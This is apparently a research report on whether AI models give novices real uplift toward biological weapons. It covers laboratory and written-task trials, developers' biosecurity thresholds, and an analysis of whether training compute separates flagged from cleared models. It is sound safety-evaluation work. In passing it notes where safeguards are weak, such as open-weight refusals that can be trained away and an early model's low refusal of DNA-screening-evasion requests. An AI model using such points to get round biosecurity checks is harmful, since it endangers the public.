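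Novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, because experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The written results come from just ten people, who each answered many questions and knew when they were using AI.

The exception was the long virology task, on which the groups did about equally well. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the key scientific paper, which they suspect left the models little to add. If so, much of the models' value on other tasks may have come from finding the right information. A section missing from the instructions and some refusals by the models also make this result less reliable.

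The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models, found a similar effect on written plans. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet-only group had written a feasible protocol, about 54% of the group with models would have done so. The institute doesn't name the models or give the number of participants.

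It also reports that in its internal laboratory studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates or comparison with people who lacked a model. The link between heavier use and success is hard to interpret because people who are making progress have more reason to keep asking questions. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of the same link in their cell culture task.

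### Why the results differ

The computer-based trials measure whether a person with a model can produce a correct answer or a workable plan. Because the person can often copy the answer without understanding it, such a trial comes close to testing the model itself. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 80% of the assisted novices said the models gave them direct answers to key questions, and the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On the molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, nearly twice the novices' average.

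In a laboratory, a novice also has to get good advice from the model, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. Hong and colleagues saw difficulties with several of these tasks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the sceptics' view that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

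The time allowed may also explain some of the gap. Participants in the laboratory had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so someone without a model could eventually find a good protocol by searching. A model that mainly saves time would then make successes come sooner more than it would increase their number, as happened in cell culture.

The results of the two kinds of trial are therefore compatible, because a model may greatly improve a novice's plan but only slightly improve the novice's chance of carrying it out. The laboratory results also do not exclude a substantial effect, since their intervals extend beyond a doubling.

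### Whether the 2025 decisions were right

Anthropic had derived a bar of 2.8-fold uplift for real-world trials. The Active Site trial's estimates were far below it, at 0.79 for completing the core tasks and 1.42 for a typical task. Both 95% intervals had an upper end of 2.62, just below the bar. Taken at face value, the trial suggests that mid-2025 models helped novices much less in a laboratory than Claude Opus 4 did in written tasks.

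The trial differed from the attack that Anthropic had in mind. That attacker has up to a year, whereas participants had 156 hours and could not study at home. Attackers might also be more persistent than the average volunteer, or better at getting help from a model. In other respects the trial was easier than an attack, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not require participants to combine the tasks into a single process. Ho and Berg had foreseen that laboratory trials could understate or overstate the risk for reasons like these.

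The trial modestly reassured people who study the risk. Parry and colleagues had asked their forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them.

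It is therefore unresolved whether Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 was above its company's threshold, although the laboratory evidence makes this less likely than it seemed in the summer of 2025. None of the trials shows that these models enabled novices to do dangerous work they could not otherwise have done. OpenAI's definition of High requires help that enables the novice, and the trial's main measure showed no sign of such help. Google DeepMind's later decision to clear Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is consistent with this evidence, but no published outside trial tested that model specifically.

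The precaution was reasonable, because the companies had to decide before any large laboratory trial had produced results, when specialists expected AI models to help considerably more than they did. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, wrote for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, whereas a company usually has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests. He also thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed.

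The evidence gives much less support to the companies' distinction between flagged and cleared models. Participants in the laboratory could switch freely between Claude Opus 4 and cleared models such as o3 and GPT-4.5, so the results can't be separated by model. In the computer-based trial, only 11% of participants used Opus 4, and Zhang and colleagues found that it made no significant difference to the results. The main models on offer were o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which their developers had placed below the threshold. Most of the large gain on written tasks must therefore have come from cleared models. Only Anthropic's own planning trial compared a flagged model with cleared ones, in groups of 8 to 10.

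## Later models treated as above the thresholds, September 2025 to November 2026

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards only to its largest models, and OpenAI treated only ChatGPT agent and its main reasoning model as High. By the autumn of 2026, both companies were applying their stronger safeguards to models of every size, including small, fast ones meant for cheap everyday use. The small models may be able to help novices as much as the flagged models of 2025 could, in which case models that give a dangerous level of help have probably become cheaper to train. Alternatively, the companies may have extended safeguards they already had to new models without finding out whether those models needed them. Open-weight models help to distinguish between these explanations, because their developers often publish the models' size and the amount of training data.

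### The first smaller models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, on 29 September 2025 under ASL-3, which had previously covered only the Opus 4 family. Sixteen days later it released the small Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, after judging that it posed only a limited risk of helping anyone make CBRN weapons.

The available scores support this split, which shows that Anthropic was not yet flagging every new model by default in October 2025. On Epoch AI's general capability index, Sonnet 4.5 scores 146.4 and Haiku 4.5 scores 140.5, and their uncertainty intervals don't overlap. Opus 4 is between them at 143.1. Haiku 4.5 is also slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had cleared in February. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page of collected benchmark results, lists Sonnet 4.5 at 40% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43% for Opus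 4.1 and 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

It is less clear that Sonnet 4.5 took less compute than Opus 4. Anthropic charged the same for it as for Sonnet 4, which suggests the two are about the same size. But Anthropic could have closed the estimated threefold compute gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 by training a model of Sonnet 4's size on more data or with much more reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.5 is therefore fair evidence that a model smaller than Opus 4 could reach the level at which Anthropic applies ASL-3, but weak evidence about how much compute that requires.

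### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's record of changes, the new version introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all the models the company has deployed. In its later system cards, Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make known chemical or biological weapons.
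- **CB-2:** the model could give a well-resourced team the rare expertise it would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but excludes radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons on 26 May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind, so verdicts from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable.

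In its summaries of recent models, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These are the large, mid-sized and small models it released in September and October 2026. The Haiku model of a year earlier was below the lower threshold.

Because Haiku 5.5 was not at the frontier, Anthropic tested it less thoroughly than its leading models, running only automated tests of biological and chemical ability, without experts or human participants. On four tests related to CB-1, Haiku 5.5 scored about the same as or higher than Claude Sonnet 5, but lower than Claude Opus 5. Both of those models already had the same safeguards. The comparison shows that Haiku 5.5 belonged with models Anthropic was already protecting, but it doesn't measure how much any of them would help a novice.

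Such light testing makes sense if the company has already decided to apply the safeguards. As with OpenAI and GPT-5, the safeguards already existed, so flagging Haiku 5.5 probably took less work than gathering the evidence to clear it. However, filters probably add proportionally more to the running cost of a small model than of a large one.

Anthropic's current models all have the same CB-1 status, but their safeguards differ. Opus 5.5 has broader protections, which also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm. Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower protections that Anthropic used for Opus 5. The difference reflects Anthropic's rough estimates of how well each model could help develop new weapons. Anthropic rates Sonnet 5.5 as similar to Opus 5 or below it. But it rates Haiku 5.5 as below Opus 5 and "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which seems to put Sonnet 5.5 above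 Opus 5.

Outside reviewers examined the public evidence for another of these verdicts, that Claude Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's most advanced models, had not reached CB-2, and agreed that it probably had not. Their main concern was that the verdict depended heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. They also suspected that one automated test, on designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. They estimated that human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources, so more inference compute might have raised its score. They objected that Anthropic had reported no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had sought outside review of other risks.

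### OpenAI's fast models

GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, was the first of OpenAI's Instant models that the company treated as High in biology. Instant models answer quickly instead of reasoning at length. In August 2025, OpenAI had applied the High label to gpt-5-thinking but not to the fast model released alongside it.

By July, OpenAI was treating the whole GPT-5.6 family as High. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, new versions of Sol and Luna then replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT. OpenAI treated both as High, so free users now also had a High model as their default.

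| Model | Released | Type | Developer's biological verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Mid-sized | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Small | ASL-2 safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | Fast | High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | Flagship, lower-cost and fastest | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Large and mid-sized | CB-1, not CB-2 |
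| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Small | CB-1, not CB-2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 | Flagship release | High |

A fast model uses less compute to run, but training it may have taken a lot. A developer can train a small model on far more text than is usual for its size, or on data that a larger model generated. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for all three of its 5.5 models, and the usual count of training compute excludes the compute used to generate that data.

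Two models trained with almost the same total compute can also differ in biological ability because of their training data, and by more in some branches of biology than in others. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI trained further on life-science data and offered only to approved organisations. On OpenAI's private test of practical laboratory work, the extra training raised the score from 55.8% to 63.2%, and the model used fewer tokens to answer. OpenAI had not trained it specifically on virology, and its score on virology troubleshooting did not rise.

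### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5 met the High threshold. In 2026 its language became firmer. It wrote that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's test results "met our threshold" for High, though a few paragraphs later it returned to the older phrase, "treating this launch as High". It also wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol "meet" the threshold, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary on the preceding flagship, also calls it clear that the model reached High, and reports that OpenAI did not place it at Critical.

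The scores give some support for firmer language. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025 and outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model, released on 17 November 2026, a score of about 61% on the same test, excluding questions it refused. This is about 17 points above o3 but only three above GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also slightly better on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on a test of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological ability.

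Mowshowitz likewise notes that results fell slightly on OpenAI's tests for High and rose a little on those for Critical. He doubts that the model deserves a Critical rating but isn't certain. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the two sets of tests, which shows how the question has changed since 2025. OpenAI now accepts that its models are High, and the uncertainty is about whether they reach Critical.

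The evidence on the Critical threshold is harder to interpret. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a simulation in which Astra had to plan and carry out weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. OpenAI has not yet defined what result would be worrying. In another exercise, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for ideas for new threats, and reported that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. This is evidence that the model is below Critical, though it rests on the judgment of only two people.

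OpenAI's firmer wording reflects much better scores on written and computer-based tasks than in 2025, not new evidence that novices succeed in a laboratory.

### Open-weight models with known compute

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has almost everything needed for a compute estimate. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token, and Reflection AI pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives:

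6 × (2.34 × 10^10) × (2.38 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Reflection AI then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so at full speed they would have completed 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of full speed, which would put this stage between 3.2 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly one to four times the pre-training compute and brings the total to between 6.5 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The total could be higher if much of the work used lower-precision number formats, which run faster, and it would be lower if some chips didn't run for the full four weeks.

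Even the top of this range is below GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and about a third of the median estimate for GPT-5. Reflection AI gave Beam and twelve other open-weight models four of SecureBio's tests, which SecureBio had also given to OpenAI's models in 2025:

| SecureBio test | Beam | Best open-weight model | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 46.0% | 44.8% |
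| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 53.7% | 58.3% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 47.6% | 44.1% |

Beam averages about 50% across the four tests, and the two OpenAI models average about 49%. The tests have only 96 to 200 questions each, so a gap of a few points means little. SecureBio has also revised some of them since 2025. The new virology test is meant to be harder to pass by shortcuts, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the old and new versions, so the revision probably doesn't explain Beam's good result.

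Refusals are a bigger problem for the comparison, because a closed model that declines to answer can look weaker than it is. In another assessment, SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in some of these sets, while Beam refused 4.9% of World-Class Biology, the second-highest rate among the thirteen open models.

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took a similar amount of compute to train. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists it with 32 billion active parameters. Moonshot AI trained the underlying K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens and, according to NVIDIA, continued with about 15 trillion more to make K2.5. By the rule, this training took 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP, not counting any reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.6, the successor to K2.5, scored 50.5% on the virology questions in Reflection AI's comparison. If Moonshot AI built K2.6 on K2.5 without much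 more pre-training, it is the second model to outscore gpt-5-thinking in virology after pre-training with well under 10^25 FLOP.

### What the written tests miss

Beam ranked first of the thirteen models on the pathogen questions but eleventh on both of SecureBio's agent tasks, which involve designing pieces of DNA and getting orders past suppliers' checks. Claude Opus 4 had stood out from its predecessor on long tasks but not on knowledge questions, so a model trained with less compute that matches flagged models on questions may still lack the abilities that worried Anthropic.

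Tests of general ability show a similar gap. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model that Moonshot AI built on K2, scores 145.1 on Epoch AI's index, slightly above Opus 4. The K2 pre-training run took about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of Epoch AI's speculative central estimate for Opus 4. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K2 Thinking weaker than Opus 4 and GPT-5 at cyber and software tasks that require many steps.

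CAISI's later reports are of limited use for biology because they focus on general capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2. Digital Today reported that CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, near GPT-5. CAISI's benchmarks for the DeepSeek model include expert-level science problems, some in biology, but no test of the model's ability to help with weapons.

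Reflection AI ran a small trial in which twenty participants without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and one Kimi user's 56 points made up about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

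That conclusion is too strong. The trial had no group working without a model, so it could compare Beam with Kimi K3 but not measure uplift from either. The participants also had less training than the people Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds describe. The many zeros do suggest that models with high scores on virology questions didn't easily help complete beginners produce a usable plan.

### A fall in compute or a habit of caution

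The compute needed to score well has fallen, at least on written biology tests. Training GPT-4.5 took somewhere between 1 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to TakeOverBench. Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions of the test's newer version, with at most about a sixth of that compute. Text-only questions are somewhat easier for models (gpt-5-thinking scored about five points higher with the images left out), but this explains only a small part of the difference.

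Most of this fall in the necessary compute had already happened by the summer of 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with perhaps 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was close to o3 on several biological tests that August, after OpenAI had trained it further. Beam probably took more compute than gpt-oss-120b. The open-weight models therefore suggest that the flagged models of 2025 had used far more compute than they needed for those scores, and that developers of small models caught up later by applying the same reasoning methods. They don't show that the necessary compute kept falling after the first determinations.

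Routine precaution explains much of the rest. The labels would have spread through Anthropic's and OpenAI's model ranges in the same way if the companies had only become more willing to flag models. Haiku 4.5 is the best evidence that the labels still depended on ability in late 2025, since Anthropic could have put that model under ASL-3 too and chose not to. By autumn 2026, neither company's newest range included a model below the lower threshold. Without such models for comparison, the companies' determinations can no longer help locate a boundary in training compute.

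Open-weight developers face the opposite incentive, because they can't enforce safeguards after release. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests in BioTIER, a SecureBio test of refusals, but anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals away. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a similar figure, 66%, for OpenAI's model. OpenAI, however, can correct its models after outsiders find a weakness, as it did when an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading DNA screening.

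Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", even though Beam's average score on the four tests was about the same as that of gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI had treated as High. The companies use different baselines. OpenAI considers what a model adds to the tools available in 2021, while Reflection AI considers what Beam adds to comparable open-weight models already in circulation. Under Reflection AI's standard, each new release can count as a small addition, no matter how capable open models as a group have become.

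## Whether a level of training compute separates the two groups of models

Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest ranges include no cleared models, so a search for a dividing line has to use earlier verdicts. The table covers fifteen models that received verdicts between March 2024 and August 2025. The companies cleared eleven as below the threshold. They flagged the other four, applying the safeguards to three as a precaution and placing Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at a warning level.

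| Model | Released | Verdict | Central estimate (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Cleared | 1.6 × 10^25 | Not given | Low-precision |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Cleared | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1–5 × 10^25 | Low-precision |
| o1 | December 2024 | Cleared | None | 1–6.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Cleared | None | None | None |
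| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Cleared | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | Low-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Cleared | 6.4 × 10^25 (from scores) or 2.6 × 10^26 (from hardware) | 1–6 × 10^26 | Low-precision |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Cleared | None | Probably above 10^25 | Speculative |
| o3 | April 2025 | Cleared | None | 1–6.5 × 10^25 | Speculative |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Cleared | None | Probably below 10^25 | None |
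| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Cleared | 5.0 × 10^25 | Not given | Speculative |
| **Claude Opus 4** | May 2025 | Flagged | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| **ChatGPT agent** | July 2025 | Flagged | None | 1.0 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 | Rough bounds |
| **Gemini 2.5 Deep Think** | August 2025 | Flagged, later cleared | None | Probably above 10^25 | Rough bound |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Cleared | 3.0 × 10^24 | 2.2–7.5 × 10^24 | Firm (chip-hours disclosed) |
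| **GPT-5** | August 2025 | Flagged | 5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 | Rough |

The labels "low-precision" and "speculative" are Epoch AI's. GPT-4, Grok 3 and Grok 4 are missing because no company gave them a formal verdict.

Only two of the four flagged models have a central estimate of training compute. The range for every flagged model also overlaps with that of at least one cleared model, so the table can't prove that a level of compute separates the two groups. It can still show whether the central estimates suggest such a level.

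### Eight pairs

If danger began at some level of training compute, every flagged model would have taken more compute than every cleared one. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 can be compared in this way with four cleared models from the same two companies, using the figures from Epoch AI's list for the cleared models:

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.4 × 10^25) | GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25) | Claude Sonnet 4 (5.0 × 10^25) | GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10^25) |
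|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) | Expected order | Expected order | Expected order | Expected order |
| GPT-5 (5 × 10^25) | Expected order | Expected order | Tied | Reversed |

Six pairs are in the expected order, one is tied and one is reversed. If the tie counts as half, 81% of the pairs are in the expected order, compared with an average of 50% if compute were unrelated to the verdicts.

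The result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute. If OpenAI used more than 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train it, GPT-4.5 also ranks above Opus 4. Five of the eight pairs are then in the expected order, one is tied and two are reversed, which gives 69% if the tie counts as half.

The hardware evidence makes it likely that GPT-4.5 took more training compute than Opus 4. The chance that Opus 4 took more is about 8%, assuming that the errors in the two estimates are log-normal and independent. This calculation treats Epoch AI's range for Opus 4 as an 80% interval and uses an 80% interval of 1.5 to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, as the chip count and running time suggest. The chance rises to 21% if the Opus 4 estimate is centred on 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the middle of its range.

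Another rough check uses a comment in *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a LessWrong discussion. The commenter puts the leading training systems at about 7 × 10^18 operations a second in 2022 and about 10^20 in 2024, and matches GPT-4 to the first and GPT-4.5 to the second. If both systems ran for the same time at the same utilisation, GPT-4.5 took about 14 times GPT-4's compute, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

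Another test is to place the dividing line where it misclassifies the fewest models. With the listed figure for GPT-4.5, a line at 10^26 FLOP misclassifies one of the six models, because it misses GPT-5. With the hardware figure, every possible line misclassifies at least two. For example, a line at 10^26 misses GPT-5 and wrongly includes GPT-4.5, while one at 4 × 10^25 includes both flagged models but also GPT-4.5 and Sonnet 4. Flagging no models at all would also misclassify two, so no line improves on that with the hardware figure.

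Six models are too few for a strong conclusion in either direction. There are 15 ways to choose which two of the six are flagged, so even a perfect separation would have a 1 in 15 probability of occurring by chance. Adding gpt-oss-120b and Claude 3 Opus would raise the score, since both flagged models took more compute than either. But adding any small or old model would do the same, and an analyst could bring the score as close to 100% as they liked by adding enough of them. Comparisons are informative when the models are similar in size and date.

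The eight pairs can also be compared by general capability instead of compute. In every pair, the cleared model has the lower score on the general capability index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 150.0 for GPT-5, 143.1 for Opus 4, and between 128.3 and 142.3 for the four cleared models.

| What orders the models | Expected order | Tied | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
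| Training compute, listed figure for GPT-4.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Training compute, hardware figure for GPT-4.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Release date | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| General capability index | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Dates separate the two groups better than training compute does. But both companies became more willing to flag models during 2025 as their safeguards became ready, and their models improved over the same months, so the dates can't distinguish between those two causes. The index also separates the groups less well than this comparison suggests. Opus 4 leads Sonnet 4 by less than a point, and the uncertainty on each score is several points. Three other cleared models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score higher than Opus 4. When each flagged model is paired with each of the ten cleared models that have an index score, the flagged model scores higher in 17 of 20 pairs.

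### Adjusting for date

As methods and data improve, developers get more capability from the same compute, so 5 × 10^25 FLOP yielded more in August 2025 than it would have in February. An analyst can correct for this by multiplying the later model's compute by the efficiency gain between the two releases. GPT-5 came out about five months after GPT-4.5. If efficiency triples each year, the correction factor is 3^(5/12), or about 1.6, so GPT-5's compute is equivalent to about 8 × 10^25 FLOP at the time of GPT-4.5's release.

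The threefold rate has a long history. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* analysed 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimated about threefold, using the falling cost of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

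More recent estimates are higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. That paper tracks the least training compute used to reach each level of ability, so it measures how fast followers catch up.

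| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over five months | GPT-5 in GPT-4.5's terms |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3× | 1.6× | 7.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10× | 2.6× | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50× | 5.1× | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 60× | 5.5× | 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

GPT-5's adjusted compute exceeds the listed figure for GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, in every row. It reaches 10^26 FLOP, the bottom of GPT-4.5's range, only if the rate is more than fivefold a year, and the hardware figure of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP only at about fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho's interval. Whether the adjustment puts the two models in the expected order therefore depends mostly on which GPT-4.5 estimate is right.

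Adjusting all six models at a threefold rate, with the listed figure for GPT-4.5, puts all eight pairs in the expected order. Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.5 both come to about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 to 7.9 × 10^25, about 23% higher. That gap is far smaller than the error in any of the three estimates, so it does not establish a dividing line. Treating it as one would also be circular, because the listed figure for GPT-4.5 comes from its benchmark scores. With the hardware figure, the same adjustment leaves six pairs in the expected order and two reversed.

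Release dates may also understate the time between the two models' methods. OpenAI probably finished training GPT-4.5 five months before releasing it. If it finished training GPT-5 in June 2025, the gap was nine months. A threefold rate would then put GPT-5 at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in GPT-4.5's terms, and a tenfold rate at 2.8 × 10^26, slightly above the hardware figure. Either model can therefore be ahead under reasonable assumptions.

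A smooth yearly rate is a poor description of what happened. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, it would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year. Ho doubts that it reflects genuine progress. Developers use different data and methods at any given time, and correcting for date can't remove those differences.

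The gain may also depend on the size of the model. Ho cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If gains grow with scale, one multiplier can't be right for both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.5.

An analyst who uses the adjustment to find a threshold also has to accept that the threshold falls over time, at a rate nobody knows well. If the danger had begun at 7 × 10^25 FLOP in February 2025, a developer could have reached the same ability 21 months later with about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP if training efficiency tripled each year, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP if it increased tenfold each year.

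### From verdicts to a threshold

The inference from the companies' decisions to a compute threshold needs four premises:

1. A company's verdict tracks how much its model could help someone make a biological weapon.
2. The companies' thresholds mark roughly the same level of help.
3. The compute estimates are accurate and don't depend on the models' test scores.
4. Training compute is what produces the dangerous ability.

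Anthropic's decisions best support the first premise, that the verdicts track the models' ability. Opus 4 gave novices more help than Sonnet 4 in the planning trial, and five months later Anthropic still cleared the weaker Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's decisions support the premise much less, because it cleared o3 and then flagged gpt-5-thinking although the two had nearly the same biological scores. The trials with novices don't help test the premise, because participants mostly used cleared models or could switch between models from both groups.

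Correcting OpenAI's inconsistency would not produce a level of training compute that separates the two groups. If o3 belongs with the flagged models, that group includes a model trained with between 1 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and more of the cleared models would have used at least as much compute as a flagged one. If GPT-5 belongs with the cleared models instead, Opus 4 is the only flagged model left with a central compute estimate, and GPT-4.5, which was cleared, probably used more compute than Opus 4.

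The three threshold definitions are similar enough that comparing companies is worth trying, but vague enough that a cautious company can flag a model that another would clear. The cleared models with higher index scores than Opus 4 all came from OpenAI or Google, as one would expect if Anthropic applied a stricter standard.

Comparing models only within each company avoids this premise. Anthropic's verdicts are then consistent with a dividing line between 5.0 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but that line rests on a single flagged model, which Anthropic had decided to protect before testing it. OpenAI's verdicts aren't consistent with any line, unless GPT-4.5 took much less compute than its hardware suggests. Google's can't be tested, because neither of its models has a compute figure.

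Testing whether training compute separates the two groups requires accurate and independent estimates, but the estimates that matter most are weak. The threefold gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is much smaller than the possible error in either figure. Some errors can cancel when an analyst compares models from one company, and a few figures, such as the one for gpt-oss-120b, are firm.

The harder condition to meet is that the compute estimates be independent of test scores. Removing every estimate that draws on scores, even indirectly, eliminates Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, both Claude 4 models and the listed figure for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is then the only flagged model left, and it stays only if its estimate doesn't draw on scores. The remaining cleared models are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.5 with its hardware-based figure. This leaves three pairs to compare. GPT-5 took more compute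 than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b by the central estimates, and less than GPT-4.5.

**Compute as the cause.** Compute clearly matters when a developer changes little else. Meta trained three sizes of Llama 3.1 in much the same way, and their scores on the capability index rise with compute:

| Model | Training compute | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 115.5 |
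| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 125.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 127.7 |

xAI's models show how much the method matters too. Grok 3 took about 15 times the compute of Grok 2, and its score rose by 8 points, from 130.4 to 138.7. Grok 4 then reached 147.4, a gain of almost 9 points, although Epoch AI's estimates put its compute only slightly above Grok 3's. Epoch AI estimated Grok 2 and Grok 3 from hardware, training time and public statements, so the comparison avoids the circularity problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 139.6, also scores above GPT-4.5, at 137.2, with roughly a hundredth of the compute.

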